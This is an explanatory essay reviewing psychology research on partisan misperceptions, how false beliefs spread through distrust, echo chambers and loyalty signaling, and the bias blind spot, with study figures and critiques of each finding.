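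The error is far smaller on a feeling thermometer. In *Why partisans feel hated*, Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024) analyzed a survey of 4,389 American partisans who were interviewed before and after the 2020 presidential election. Participants rated the other party and guessed how a typical voter of that party would rate theirs. The median participant's guess was only 4 degrees too cold before the election and 7 degrees too cold after it. Before the election, the guesses did not differ significantly from the actual ratings overall. Lees and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Moore-Berg and colleagues, that describes such guesses as exaggerated.

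The scales may explain much of the contrast. Before the election, partisans gave the other party an average of 18 or 19 degrees, so nobody could overestimate their coldness by more than 18 or 19 degrees. On Landry's scale the true ratings were 70 to 80, leaving plenty of room to guess too low. But people may also judge dislike more accurately than contempt. A low rating of how evolved someone is ranks them as inferior, which a cold thermometer rating does not. If so, partisans know roughly how much the other side dislikes them but overestimate how much it looks down on them. Testing this would require asking the same people both questions, on scales with equal room for error.

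Landry isn't sure that people who give low ratings really think their opponents are subhuman. They may just want to insult them.

### Love for their own, hatred for us

Errors about motives are harder to measure, because no official survey records why a party fights. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) compares how groups explain their own actions with how their opponents explain them. The researchers asked 285 Americans how much each party's part in political conflict was motivated by kindness and compassion toward its own members, and how much by dislike of the other side. They also asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets at Israel.

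| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans (scale of 1–7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (1–4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (1–4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All the groups studied saw their own side as motivated more by love and the other side more by hate. Waytz and colleagues call this bias the motive attribution asymmetry, though they don't assume that the answers are wrong. The Israeli and Palestinian answers can be roughly checked against each other. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost exactly what Palestinians said of themselves (3.29), but they rated Palestinian love at 2.23, while Palestinians rated it at 3.34. Palestinians saw much more hatred in Israelis than Israelis reported in themselves. Either group may have flattered itself, so the comparison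 shows where the two accounts disagree without establishing which is right.

In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hate were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and more likely to think that Palestinians could not change their basic character (0.27). Believing that a group cannot improve is part of contempt, although Waytz and colleagues connect it with hatred.

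*The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found the same asymmetry in two samples of more than 600 Democrats and Republicans. It also measured how threatened people felt by the other party, with items such as whether that party held too many positions of power. Threat accounted for 12% of the variation in how people rated the other party's motives in the first study and 9% in the second, but practically none of the variation in how they rated their own party's. People who feel threatened therefore seem to think worse of the other party's motives without thinking better of their own party's.

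Hughes and Stewart did not manipulate threat, so people's beliefs about the other party's motives may have caused them to feel threatened. Someone who believes the other party acts out of hatred has good reason to feel that way. In the second study, threat also predicted motive ratings three months later. But the analysis did not adjust for people's initial ratings, so their beliefs about motives could still have come before the threat.

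The asymmetry could arise without ill will. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people show affection mostly within their own group and anger mostly in front of rivals, so each side sees a biased sample of the other's behavior. They also suggest motivated reasoning. In their last study, 331 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties, and half were eligible for money if they judged the other party accurately. Participants without the offer rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those with the offer reversed the pattern, rating its hate at 4.35 and its love at 4.70.

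Payment did not similarly improve guesses about how many Republicans are high earners. One explanation is that people can work out a motive by imagining themselves in their opponents' position, but effort won't tell them a statistic they have never seen. Another is that paid participants guessed what the other party's members would say about their own motives, which they could do without believing it. This would be a sensible way to win the money, since there is no independent record of a party's motives. Paid participants became a little more optimistic about political agreement and a little less convinced that their opponents could never change, which suggests that some of them believed their answers. They were not significantly more willing to negotiate.

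### Which comes first?

Disliking a group could be a cause or a result of having false beliefs about it. Landry suspects a loop in which people who expect contempt from the other side respond with contempt, which confirms the other side's expectations.

Lees and colleagues interviewed the same people twice, a few months apart. People who felt colder toward the other party overestimated its hostility more, and those who grew colder between the interviews also tended to become more mistaken. Stable differences between people, such as a suspicious personality, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. On a standardized scale, the link was 0.26 when comparing different people and only 0.07 when comparing each person with themselves over time. The larger figure may include the effect of stable differences, but it may also reflect years of gradual change that two interviews so close together could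 not capture.

Neither figure shows which change caused the other. Democrats might have come to like Republicans less because they thought Republicans hated them, or might have assumed more hatred because they liked Republicans less. The dispute over the election result could have caused both. Lees and colleagues also stress that people who began posting more about politics online became more accurate, but the estimate was tiny (0.015) and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

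People can also become more mistaken about their opponents when they fail to notice that those opponents have changed. After the election, partisans rated the other party about 3 degrees warmer than before, but their guesses about how the other side felt became about 1 degree colder.

*Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes* (Daxecker, Fjelde and Prasad, 2025) reports an experiment on whether misinformation makes people more hostile to other groups. After the 2021 state elections in West Bengal, India, the researchers showed people there a false message that played on divisions between social groups. They randomly chose whether to ask each person about the out-group before or after the message, and those asked afterward expressed more hostility. Correcting the message did not undo the effect.

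Misinformation can therefore raise hostility, at least for the length of a survey. But the correction did not help, as it should have if people had become hostile because they believed the message. The researchers suggest that the effect may not depend on factual belief at all. A message about a dangerous out-group may simply remind people of the conflict, and a true story about it might do the same. The experiment is better evidence that hostile messages cause hostility than that false beliefs do.

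### Correcting the errors

People who dislike a group because of false beliefs about it should dislike it less once they learn the truth. Ahler and Sood tested this in 2014. They asked one group of partisans to guess the other party's makeup and then told them the true shares. A second group guessed but did not learn the answers, and a third rated the other party before seeing any questions about its makeup.

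Partisans who learned the true shares rated the other party 6.4 degrees warmer than the third group did, but only 1.5 degrees warmer than those who had just guessed the shares. The 1.5-degree difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 degrees colder to 5 degrees warmer. Most of the warming therefore came from being asked to guess, and little, if any, from learning the true shares. Ahler and Sood may be right to suggest that having to write down a number makes people notice how implausible their mental picture is.

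Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. They pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 studies of such corrections and found only weak evidence that the corrections work. In preregistered experiments with 2,846 Americans, they changed what people believed about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, but none of these changes consistently affected hostility. They also followed 9,810 people over time and found that perceptions of the other party varied so much that a month of ordinary change would probably outweigh the effect of a correction.

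Dias and colleagues infer from these swings that people hold such beliefs too weakly for them to be a major cause of hostility. This is reasonable, but the answers could also swing because people are guessing. Someone who has never thought about the percentage of Democrats in unions will make up a new number each time, even if their picture of a typical Democrat stays the same, and that picture could still affect how they feel about Democrats.

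Other corrections have reduced hostility. In three preregistered studies with 4,154 people, Landry and colleagues used a text that took 45 seconds to read to tell American partisans that the other side dehumanized them less than most people think. Participants then dehumanized their opponents less, and the effect was still present a week later (*Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions*). In a study of 202 people from Puryear's *Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide*, participants dehumanized a political opponent less after learning that this person condemned basic moral wrongs.

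These studies differ from Dias and colleagues' in what people learned. Learning that your opponents don't think of you as an animal removes a reason to retaliate in a way that learning how many of them belong to unions does not. Puryear's participants also learned about one opponent, and people can think better of an individual without changing their minds about the party. But relevance can't explain everything, because a party's support for undemocratic practices matters a great deal to its opponents, and correcting beliefs about that did not consistently reduce hostility either.

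Results may also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Landry's participants learned how other people had answered a question about dehumanization and then answered a similar one themselves, so some may have taken the correction as a guide to what a normal answer is. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 483 Americans. Some were shown how little the other party supported ten violent or undemocratic acts, and then everyone was asked how far they supported the same acts themselves. Those who saw the data reported less support than those who didn't, most clearly when a chart showed every opponent's answer as a dot. Markant and colleagues note that Landry's correction also reduced general animosity toward the other party, which is evidence against the idea that people were just following a norm. They also cite an experiment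 by James Druckman in which corrections stopped working once people read that polls are uncertain or that other evidence disagreed, as people often would outside a laboratory.

Correcting people's beliefs about the average opponent may also be the wrong approach. In a talk titled *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans’ attitudes*, Yphtach Lelkes, who also worked on the study by Dias and colleagues, argued that inattentive participants and a popular way of asking the question make people seem more mistaken about the typical opponent than they are. Their real mistake is to underestimate how much opponents differ from one another, and correcting it did reduce animosity.

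None of these corrections concerned how clever or well informed opponents are. Hartman and colleagues recommend trying corrections that do, and these would address contempt more directly.

People also misjudge their own side's hostility. According to *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, an overview of recent research, You and Lee found that partisans overestimate how much their fellow partisans hate the other party, and feel more pressure to hate it than most of them would like. Correcting this overestimate lowered affective polarization in their experiment. A person could therefore express contempt for a rival group largely to match friends who privately feel less of it than they show.

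## How does a false belief come to be shared by a group?

If the members of a group each made different mistakes, they could correct many of them by comparing what they know. But a group can keep a false belief when its members don't trust the people who have evidence against it. Members may also gain status by holding the belief, or go along with it because they misjudge what the others think.

### When disagreement destroys trust

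Doctors have argued for decades about whether Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, often survives a short course of antibiotics. A minority say it does, and they treat patients with long courses. Most doctors think these patients have other illnesses or lasting damage from an infection that is already gone, and they point to randomized trials in which long courses didn't help. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) observe in *Scientific Polarization* that both sides want to help patients and read the same articles, yet each discounts the other's evidence. The majority consider the minority quacks, and the minority think the majority's research serves industry.

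O'Connor and Weatherall built a computer model of how honest researchers could become divided. In a medical version of it, doctors choose between an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one, which is slightly better, though the doctors know only that it could be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that the new treatment is better. Those who are more than 50% confident try it on some patients and report the results to everyone. The rest keep using the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one. If all the doctors trust every report and follow Bayes' rule, they always end up agreeing, usually on the better treatment.

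O'Connor and Weatherall then made the doctors trust a report less the further its author's belief was from their own. Their rule works out as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − w) × (belief after fully trusting the report) + w × (old belief)

w = m × d, up to a maximum of 1

Here d is the gap between the two doctors' beliefs, and m sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows. When w reaches 1, the doctor ignores the report.

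Suppose the new treatment works in either 60% or 40% of patients, and m is 2, so doctors ignore anyone whose belief is at least 50 points from their own. Believers start out 60% sure that the new treatment is better, and skeptics 20% sure. The believers try it on ten patients and it works for seven. That result is about five times as likely if the treatment is better than if it is worse, so the believers go from 60% to 88%. Skeptics who fully trusted the report would go from 20% to 56%. But the skeptics here start 40 points away from the believers, so w is 0.8 and they move only a fifth of the way to 56%, reaching 27%. The gap is now 61 points, so the skeptics ignore everything the believers report from then on. The table shows what happens if the believers get the same result each time.

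| | Believers | Skeptics who discount | Skeptics who trust fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After one report | 88% | 27% | 56% |
| After two reports | 97% | 27% | 86% |
| After three reports | 99% | 27% | 97% |

Skeptics who trust the first report become more than 50% confident in the treatment, so they would also start trying it themselves. Skeptics who discount the report never try the treatment, so they never get evidence of their own.

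Trust can shrink even while both sides move toward the truth. In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, two people start out 60% and 30% confident in a true claim, and rise to 88% and 45% after the same report. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the skeptic will trust the next report less.

In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations of groups of 2 to 20 people, run with many different settings, half of the runs ended in lasting division, 40% in agreement on the better option and 10% in agreement on the worse one. These shares depend on the settings they chose, but greater distrust generally led to more division and left more people with the false belief. In another version of the model, people treat reports from a source they strongly distrust as evidence for the opposite. Skeptics then become more and more certain of the wrong answer.

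People in the model discount a report because of who made it, regardless of what it shows. They don't dislike anyone or hope for a particular answer, so this isn't motivated reasoning. Contempt could make the problem worse by raising m, since someone who despises the other side might stop listening after a smaller disagreement. O'Connor and Weatherall did not test this interpretation of their model.

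The division becomes permanent only if trust falls to zero. Ann and Ben, the two readers of the gun-law report, came to trust its source to different degrees, but both still moved toward the evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall similarly found that people who always kept some influence on one another eventually agreed, although this took two or three times as long with m at 1 as with full trust. Contempt could therefore make a division permanent if it led people to give a group's evidence no weight.

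The model also makes distrust look worse than it often is, because everyone in it reports honestly. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which tobacco companies created in 1954 and which spread misleading results about smoking. A group that includes such a source does better if its members can learn to ignore that source, so distrust may sometimes be justified.

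In other models, division can have other causes, such as the desire to conform in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018). The paper calls this a "how-possibly" result, meaning that it shows how something could happen without showing that it does. Similarly, the distrust model shows only how doctors could have become divided over Lyme disease. The best remedy depends on the cause. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers whom both sides might trust to review the evidence, but that would do less for doctors who were mainly following their colleagues.

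### Bubbles and echo chambers

Skeptics in the model hear all the reports but still don't learn from them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes this situation from a simple lack of information. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all reliable professors of art might learn everything about new exhibitions in New York and miss that their country is sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust outsiders, and the group's shared beliefs include reasons for distrusting them.

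People in a bubble can easily become too confident. In Nguyen's example, someone picks advisers because they favor the Paleo diet, then takes their agreement as evidence that the diet works. But people in a bubble have no particular reason to dismiss an outsider who disagrees, so new information can change their minds. Members of an echo chamber do have a reason to dismiss outsiders, and hearing from them may even strengthen the members' belief.

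Nguyen illustrates this with an imaginary cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the cult, and that outsiders will deny it. When outsiders do deny it, the followers expected as much, so their belief isn't weakened. Nguyen adds that the correct prediction gives followers some reason to trust the leader more. That reason is weak at best, because outsiders would deny the ghosts whether or not they existed.

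Something similar happened with Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that liberal politicians ran a child sex trafficking ring from the pizza restaurant Comet Ping Pong. Edgar Welch, a member of an online forum devoted to the theory, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other members concluded that Welch was a paid actor. They discredited a fellow member because he reported evidence against the theory.

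Nguyen thinks people probably create or maintain most echo chambers deliberately, to gain power. He draws on research by Jamieson and Cappella on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who constantly attacked the mainstream media and explained away opposing views. In the distrust model, ordinary disagreement can make people stop believing each other, so a leader may not be necessary. But a leader who kept giving listeners reasons to distrust outsiders would presumably speed this up, as would partisan media that make people dislike outsiders more.

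It isn't clear how common echo chambers are. Nelson and Webster argued that they don't exist, because American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites for similar amounts of time. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since a person can read a newspaper every day and believe none of it. A similar objection applies to much of the evidence that echo chambers exist. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a review in which 50 of 55 studies found some evidence of them. But it defines echo chambers as clusters of like-minded people in a network, and some of these could be bubbles. To find an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, researchers would have to measure how much people believe the outsiders they hear.

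### Beliefs that show loyalty

People may also hold a belief because their group rewards them for it. Funkhouser's *A tribal mind* (2020) argues that some beliefs, such as denial of climate change, work as signals, which others notice and respond to by treating the believer better. Hear This Idea's page about its podcast interview *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* explains signals with the example of a peacock's tail. The tail is heavy and attracts predators, so a peacock that survives with one must be strong and healthy.

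A group could favor a false belief over a true one because stating the false belief is a better signal of loyalty. Suppose 95% of a party's loyal supporters accept some plain fact, and so do 95% of everyone else. The party learns nothing about a person's loyalty from hearing them state it. But if 40% of loyal supporters and only 2% of everyone else accept some absurd claim, hearing a person state it raises the odds that they are loyal by a factor of 20. Williams has proposed that groups sometimes embrace beliefs because outsiders find them absurd.

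False beliefs can also harm the people who hold them. In *Thoughts for Sale*, a Cardiff University blog post, Funkhouser describes a person whose skepticism about COVID-19 pleases their friends but leads them to refuse the vaccine. Such a belief is worth holding only if its social benefits are at least as large as the harm from being wrong. If people respond to this trade-off, they should hold false beliefs mostly about matters where a mistake does them little personal harm. For instance, most voters lose nothing by misjudging the unemployment rate under the last president.

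People who want to hold a belief still need reasons for it, if Kunda is right that they must be able to defend it to a neutral observer, but other people can supply those reasons. Williams describes a "market for rationalisations", in which people reward writers, broadcasters and friends with money or attention for good arguments in favour of what they already want to believe. One skilled writer can then give a whole group the same arguments. This helps explain how individual motives could produce a shared belief, and why the group may have many arguments for it that seem sound.

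A person can signal loyalty without believing what they say. Partisans who repeat an absurd claim get the approval of other partisans whether or not they believe it, and those who don't believe it can avoid acting on it when doing so would harm them. The American Psychological Association's statement on misinformation says that people share claims they know to be false when they expect social rewards. It adds that many others avoid sharing false claims to protect their reputations, so the reward must depend on who is listening.

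In *The Signaling Mind*, Funkhouser argues that beliefs expressing identity are "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". One argument for this is that people are good at working out what others really think, so someone who only pretends to believe risks being found out. That risk would matter most among people who know each other well, and much less in a post to strangers. Some philosophers instead think these beliefs are closer to make-believe, a view Westra (2023) discusses.

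How people act can help show whether they believe a claim or are playing along. Welch took a rifle to the restaurant, so he almost certainly believed that children were in danger there. People who only discussed Pizzagate online might have believed it or been playing along.

### What people think their own side feels

Anyone who wants to fit in with a group has to guess what its members think, and may guess wrong. You and Lee (2024), in *Explanations of and interventions against affective polarization*, asked 237 American partisans to rate the other party on a feeling thermometer and to guess how the average member of each party would rate the opposing one. Participants thought their own party felt colder toward the other party than it did. These guesses accounted for about 13% of the variation in participants' own feelings toward the other party, while guesses about how the other party felt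 toward them accounted for under 2%.

You and Lee then reanalyzed Mernyk and colleagues' survey of 702 partisans about their support for political violence. People's beliefs about how much their own side supported it accounted for 52% of the variation in their own support, while their beliefs about the other side's support accounted for none.

These figures may exaggerate the influence of the group. People often assume that others feel as they do, so a person who hates the other party may expect fellow partisans to hate it too. You and Lee acknowledge this, so they ran an experiment with 432 people. They told some participants how their own side really felt about the other party, some how the other party felt about their side, some both, and some neither.

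The reduction in affective polarization that *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* reports appeared only among Republicans. Learning how their own side felt reduced their polarization by about 20 degrees. For Democrats, the estimate was a 10-degree increase, which was not significant. Averaged over both parties, the change was about 5 degrees, which could easily be due to chance. Learning how the other party felt had no detectable effect on either group.

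You and Lee suggest that the correction was stronger for Republicans, who learned that their side was 36 to 51% warmer toward Democrats than people guessed, compared with 18 to 24% for Democrats. This difference could explain a smaller improvement among Democrats, but not a change in the wrong direction, if that change was real. A 20-degree drop is also suspiciously large compared with the effects of Kim's writing tasks and the trust games. As with Landry's correction, some participants may have copied the answer they had just seen.

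*Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* also describes a similar experiment by Pradella on empathy. Partisans said they felt more empathy for the other party than they expected fellow partisans to feel. They reported still more after learning that their own side approved of such empathy, but also after learning that their own side disapproved. If people were simply following the norm, learning of disapproval should have lowered their empathy. Perhaps just thinking about group pressure makes people resist it.

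It is easier to explain why people misjudge the norm. You and Lee think people asked about a typical supporter may picture a politician who is often in the news. Zimmerman and colleagues found that Twitter users tend to repost relatively extreme members of their own side, which would make that side look more hostile than it is.

In principle, acting on such a mistake could make it true. Suppose a party's members rate the other party at 30 degrees on average but think the average is a more hostile 20. If each of them moves halfway toward that supposed average, the real one falls to 25. If they again guess 10 degrees too low and move halfway, it falls to 20, which was their first guess. You and Lee describe a loop of this kind, but they did not follow people over time to see whether it happens.

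All of this concerns hostility, and You and Lee did not test whether people also adopt false beliefs about the world to match their group. They also asked only how the average member feels, and people may believe that their friends hate the other party without thinking that those friends expect them to hate it too.

### Do people believe what they say?

Surveys can't distinguish a shared false belief from a false answer that people give to support their side. One way to tell them apart is to pay people for correct answers, as Thaler did, so that pretending costs them money. Bullock and colleagues and Prior and colleagues both published such experiments in 2015. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) reports that payments in these studies have consistently reduced disagreement between partisans, though by very different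 amounts. Many of the answers were therefore probably insincere.

Those studies mostly used claims that had already been in the news or subjects with published official figures. Stein and colleagues suspected that payment would do less when people had no way of knowing the answer. They chose 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals, summarized each in a tweet-length message, and made half of the messages false by reversing the finding. Across three experiments, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged the messages.

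In the first experiment, some participants received a flat fee, while others gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The second experiment raised the amount to $1.50. The table shows the percentage of messages that participants judged true.

| Messages | Flat fee: congenial | Flat fee: uncongenial | Paid for accuracy: congenial | Paid for accuracy: uncongenial |
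|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (10 cents) | 68.1 | 40.0 | 65.8 | 46.5 |
| False (10 cents) | 52.1 | 26.2 | 41.8 | 25.2 |
| True ($1.50) | 63.1 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 38.6 |
| False ($1.50) | 51.2 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 22.5 |

Payment reduced the difference between congenial and uncongenial messages by about 34% in the first experiment and 22% in the second. Larger stakes didn't reduce it further, so the remaining bias was probably not due to the small sums. In the second experiment, this remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each, more than half of the bonus they could have earned.

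Applying signal detection theory to these averages gives a pattern like the one Gawronski and colleagues found. With $1.50 at stake, participants were equally poor at telling true from false for congenial and uncongenial messages, with a sensitivity of about 0.5 for both. But their threshold for judging a message true was lower for congenial messages (about −0.1) than for uncongenial ones (about 0.5).

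Participants might have been unsure and used their politics to break the tie. To test this, Stein and colleagues changed the payments in the third experiment so that calling a message false always earned nothing. In one version, correctly calling a message true earned 50 cents and wrongly calling one true cost $1.50. To maximize their earnings, participants should then call a message true only if they are more than 75% sure of it. In the other version, the gain was $1.50 and the loss was 50 cents, which lowered the threshold to 25%.

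Partisan bias persisted in both versions, and Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their mistakes. They are probably right, although few participants are likely to have worked out the percentages. The bias also shrank somewhat more when the penalty for wrongly calling a message true was large (by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones) than when it was small (27% and 36%), so some participants may have been guessing along party lines.

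Even sincere bias could come from prior knowledge rather than a motive, and Stein and colleagues did not design their experiments to rule this out. Some participants may also have given the answer they expected social scientists to favor. If so, their real beliefs differed even more than their answers did.

The older and newer results are consistent if people pretend mainly when they know the answer. A partisan who has seen the official unemployment rate can deny it to make a point, and payment gives them a reason to stop. When nobody around them knows the truth, they have nothing to deny, so they go by what seems plausible. But Stein and colleagues did not test familiar claims alongside the unfamiliar ones, so differences in participants or procedure could explain part of the contrast.

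Payment experiments may also miss much of the insincerity in everyday politics. Their participants answer online, with no friends to impress, and according to the signaling theory, people repeat false claims because of the audience. A claim that some members repeat only to show loyalty could still become a sincere belief among the rest, because, according to the American Psychological Association's statement, people generally find misinformation more believable when it comes from their own group.

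## Why do people think they are less biased than others?

Many participants in Stein and colleagues' experiments confidently accepted false claims that suited their politics, even when mistakes cost them money. They presumably thought they were judging the claims fairly. People generally find it easier to see bias in others than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which forensic experts considered bias a problem among their peers but saw much less of it in their own work.

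### Students, travelers and children

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases. These included taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure, judging new evidence by whether it fits existing beliefs, and seeing the media as hostile to one's own side. The descriptions used "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". Students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

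Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their average classmate. The gap was smaller, but the students still rated themselves as less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates. When each of the eight biases was tested separately, the difference was statistically significant for only four. The students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. They had no obvious reason to despise their classmates, so people can have a bias blind spot without contempt.

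Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated these surveys in Hong Kong and the United States in 2021. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others. Unlike the original students, they also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination. The standardized gap was 1.00 for biases and 0.34 for shortcomings. Mandel and colleagues call the replication successful, while FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists the outcome as mixed.

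Children show the blind spot by about the age of seven. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, told American children aged 7 to 10 about people who, for example, pick their best friend as the winner of a contest even though someone else did better. In one experiment, 47 children rated how much they and "a regular kid" did such things, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). They rated the regular kid 0.63 points higher for biased behavior, but only 0.20 points higher for neutral behavior such as liking to get presents. The gap for biased behavior was wider among the older children. They rated themselves much as the younger ones did, but rated the regular kid as more biased.

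### Can most people be right?

Most people in a group can be less biased than the group's average. Suppose eight people in a group of ten have a bias score of 4 and the other two score 9. The average is 5, so eight of the ten are less biased than average. But if everyone judged both themselves and the average correctly, their ratings of themselves would also average 5. In Pronin and colleagues' second survey, students rated themselves and their own class, and the average self-rating differed from the average rating of the class by 0.8 points. If the students who answered were typical of the class, they were wrong as a group, although some were probably right about themselves.

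People may think they are less biased than others because they underestimate their own bias, overestimate other people's, or both. Overestimating other people's bias seems to explain part of the gap. Kruger and Gilovich found in 1999 that people expected others' judgments to be more biased than they were.

Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability, objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves as better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and predicted how they would rate on the most objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 thought they would rate worse than they had said. Most of the rest stood by their ratings, and 10 thought they had been too modest.

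If half of the 91 students were better than average, at most 46 of the 79 who said so were right and at least 33 were wrong. Since only 19 admitted to exaggerating, at least 14 were wrong and denied it. But a student who knew only these numbers could reasonably think they had a 58% chance (46 in 79) of being above average. People can't tell whether they have shown a bias just from learning that it is common. Chandrashekar and colleagues got a similar result with 621 Americans, 18% of whom admitted rating themselves too favorably.

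### Wanting to look good

One explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. Pronin and colleagues looked for it by surveying 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport about a longer list of biases. Six psychology students rated how badly each bias reflects on a person and how likely people are to notice it in themselves. Travelers claimed to be 0.61 points less prone than the average traveler to the eight biases that looked worst, but no less prone to the eight that looked more forgivable.

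This fits self-enhancement, but the biases that looked worst were mostly also the hardest to notice. Travelers claimed an advantage of 0.53 points on the eight least noticeable biases and almost none on the rest, so we can't separate the two explanations with this survey. Pronin and colleagues suspect the explanations are connected. People who notice a failing try to correct it, and if they can't, they may decide that everyone has it and it is forgivable.

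In the replication, people claimed to be better than others even on shortcomings they would notice, which suggests that self-enhancement has some effect. They claimed a larger advantage on biases, so there may be another cause as well.

### Looking inward

The introspection illusion is a second possible cause. People who wonder whether they were biased search their thoughts for a sign of it, such as a wish for a certain answer. Most biases leave no such sign, so people find nothing and conclude that they were fair. They may even remember trying to be fair. They can't search another person's thoughts, so they look at what that person did and suspect bias if the person reached a self-serving conclusion.

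The earlier example shows why the search fails. A reader who checks unwelcome studies more often than welcome ones would remember the flaws they found but not the ones they missed.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), whose work Mandel and colleagues describe, asked people how they had judged their own or others' susceptibility to bias. People judging themselves said they had relied more on looking for biased thoughts and motives than on how people generally behave, while those judging others said the reverse.

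Mandel and colleagues only partly confirmed this with 404 Canadians and Americans. Participants said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, both when judging others and when judging themselves, though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. Those who favored introspection for themselves had slightly larger blind spots, but this explained only about 1% of the differences between people. Participants also had to report how they had reached their judgments, which they may not have known if introspection is as unreliable as the theory implies.

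In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (2005), Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross present evidence that depends less on such reports. Cornell University students predicted how likely they were, compared with other students, to get a good job, develop lung cancer or live past 80. They and other students then judged how far wishful thinking had influenced these predictions. The other students saw more bias in predictions that were further from what people would expect a student to say (a correlation of 0.45), but the students who had made the predictions did not (−0.01). Each correlation came from only about 25 students, but a second experiment on ratings of personal traits found a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.09.

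Students also suspected more bias in predictions they might make in general than in the ones they had just made. Introspection can explain this too, because people can search their thoughts about a judgment they remember making but not about judgments they haven't made yet.

### Taking one's own view for reality

Naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is, can also lead people to think they are less biased than others, because they may think that anyone who disagrees with them is biased, not just ignorant.

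Ann, from the earlier example, was 80% sure that the gun law worked. If the research institute had reported that the law failed, she would still have given the institute a 29% chance of being careful, because she allowed that she might be wrong. Someone who treated their own view as fact would put that chance at zero after a single contrary report.

In another experiment by Pronin and colleagues, 20 pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The researchers gave them invented scores, assigning a high score to one student in each pair and a low score to the other at random. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid than the other did. The researchers then described this self-serving pattern and showed the students each other's scores and opinions. Students in those 15 pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than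 their own, with average ratings of 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves on a seven-point scale.

Most of this gap came from students with high scores, who saw much more bias in their partner's complaints than in their own satisfaction. Students with low scores saw only slightly more bias in their partner than in themselves. Partners never got the same score, so the experiment can't show whether people would also see bias in a partner who agreed with them.

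In late 2000, as violence rose between Israelis and Palestinians, Ehrlinger and colleagues asked Jewish, Arab and Muslim students at campus events whether a personal connection to the conflict gave someone an illuminating perspective or a biased one. Some students judged their own perspective, and others judged that of a person from the opposing side. Students on both sides saw the other side's background as more of a source of bias than their own. Arab and Muslim students considered their own background a source of insight, while Jewish students considered theirs neither particularly illuminating nor biasing.

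In another experiment, Cornell students imagined a student committee discussing either affirmative action or whether to open the varsity weight room to intramural athletes, who play in campus leagues. They judged how one member's ethnicity or athletic status would affect that member's ability to see the issue clearly. The table uses a scale from −8 to 8, where positive scores mean it would help and negative scores mean it would hurt.

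| Who judged | Committee member from their own group | Committee member from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| Minority students | 2.9 | −2.4 |
| Varsity athletes | 2.4 | −4.2 |
| Intramural athletes | 0.9 | −2.1 |

When students judged someone from their own group, they still had no direct access to that person's thoughts. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that they used their own thoughts instead. Naive realism offers a simpler explanation, since people from the same group are more likely to share a student's view and so seem to the student to see the issue clearly. Students' favoritism toward their own group could also produce the same scores.

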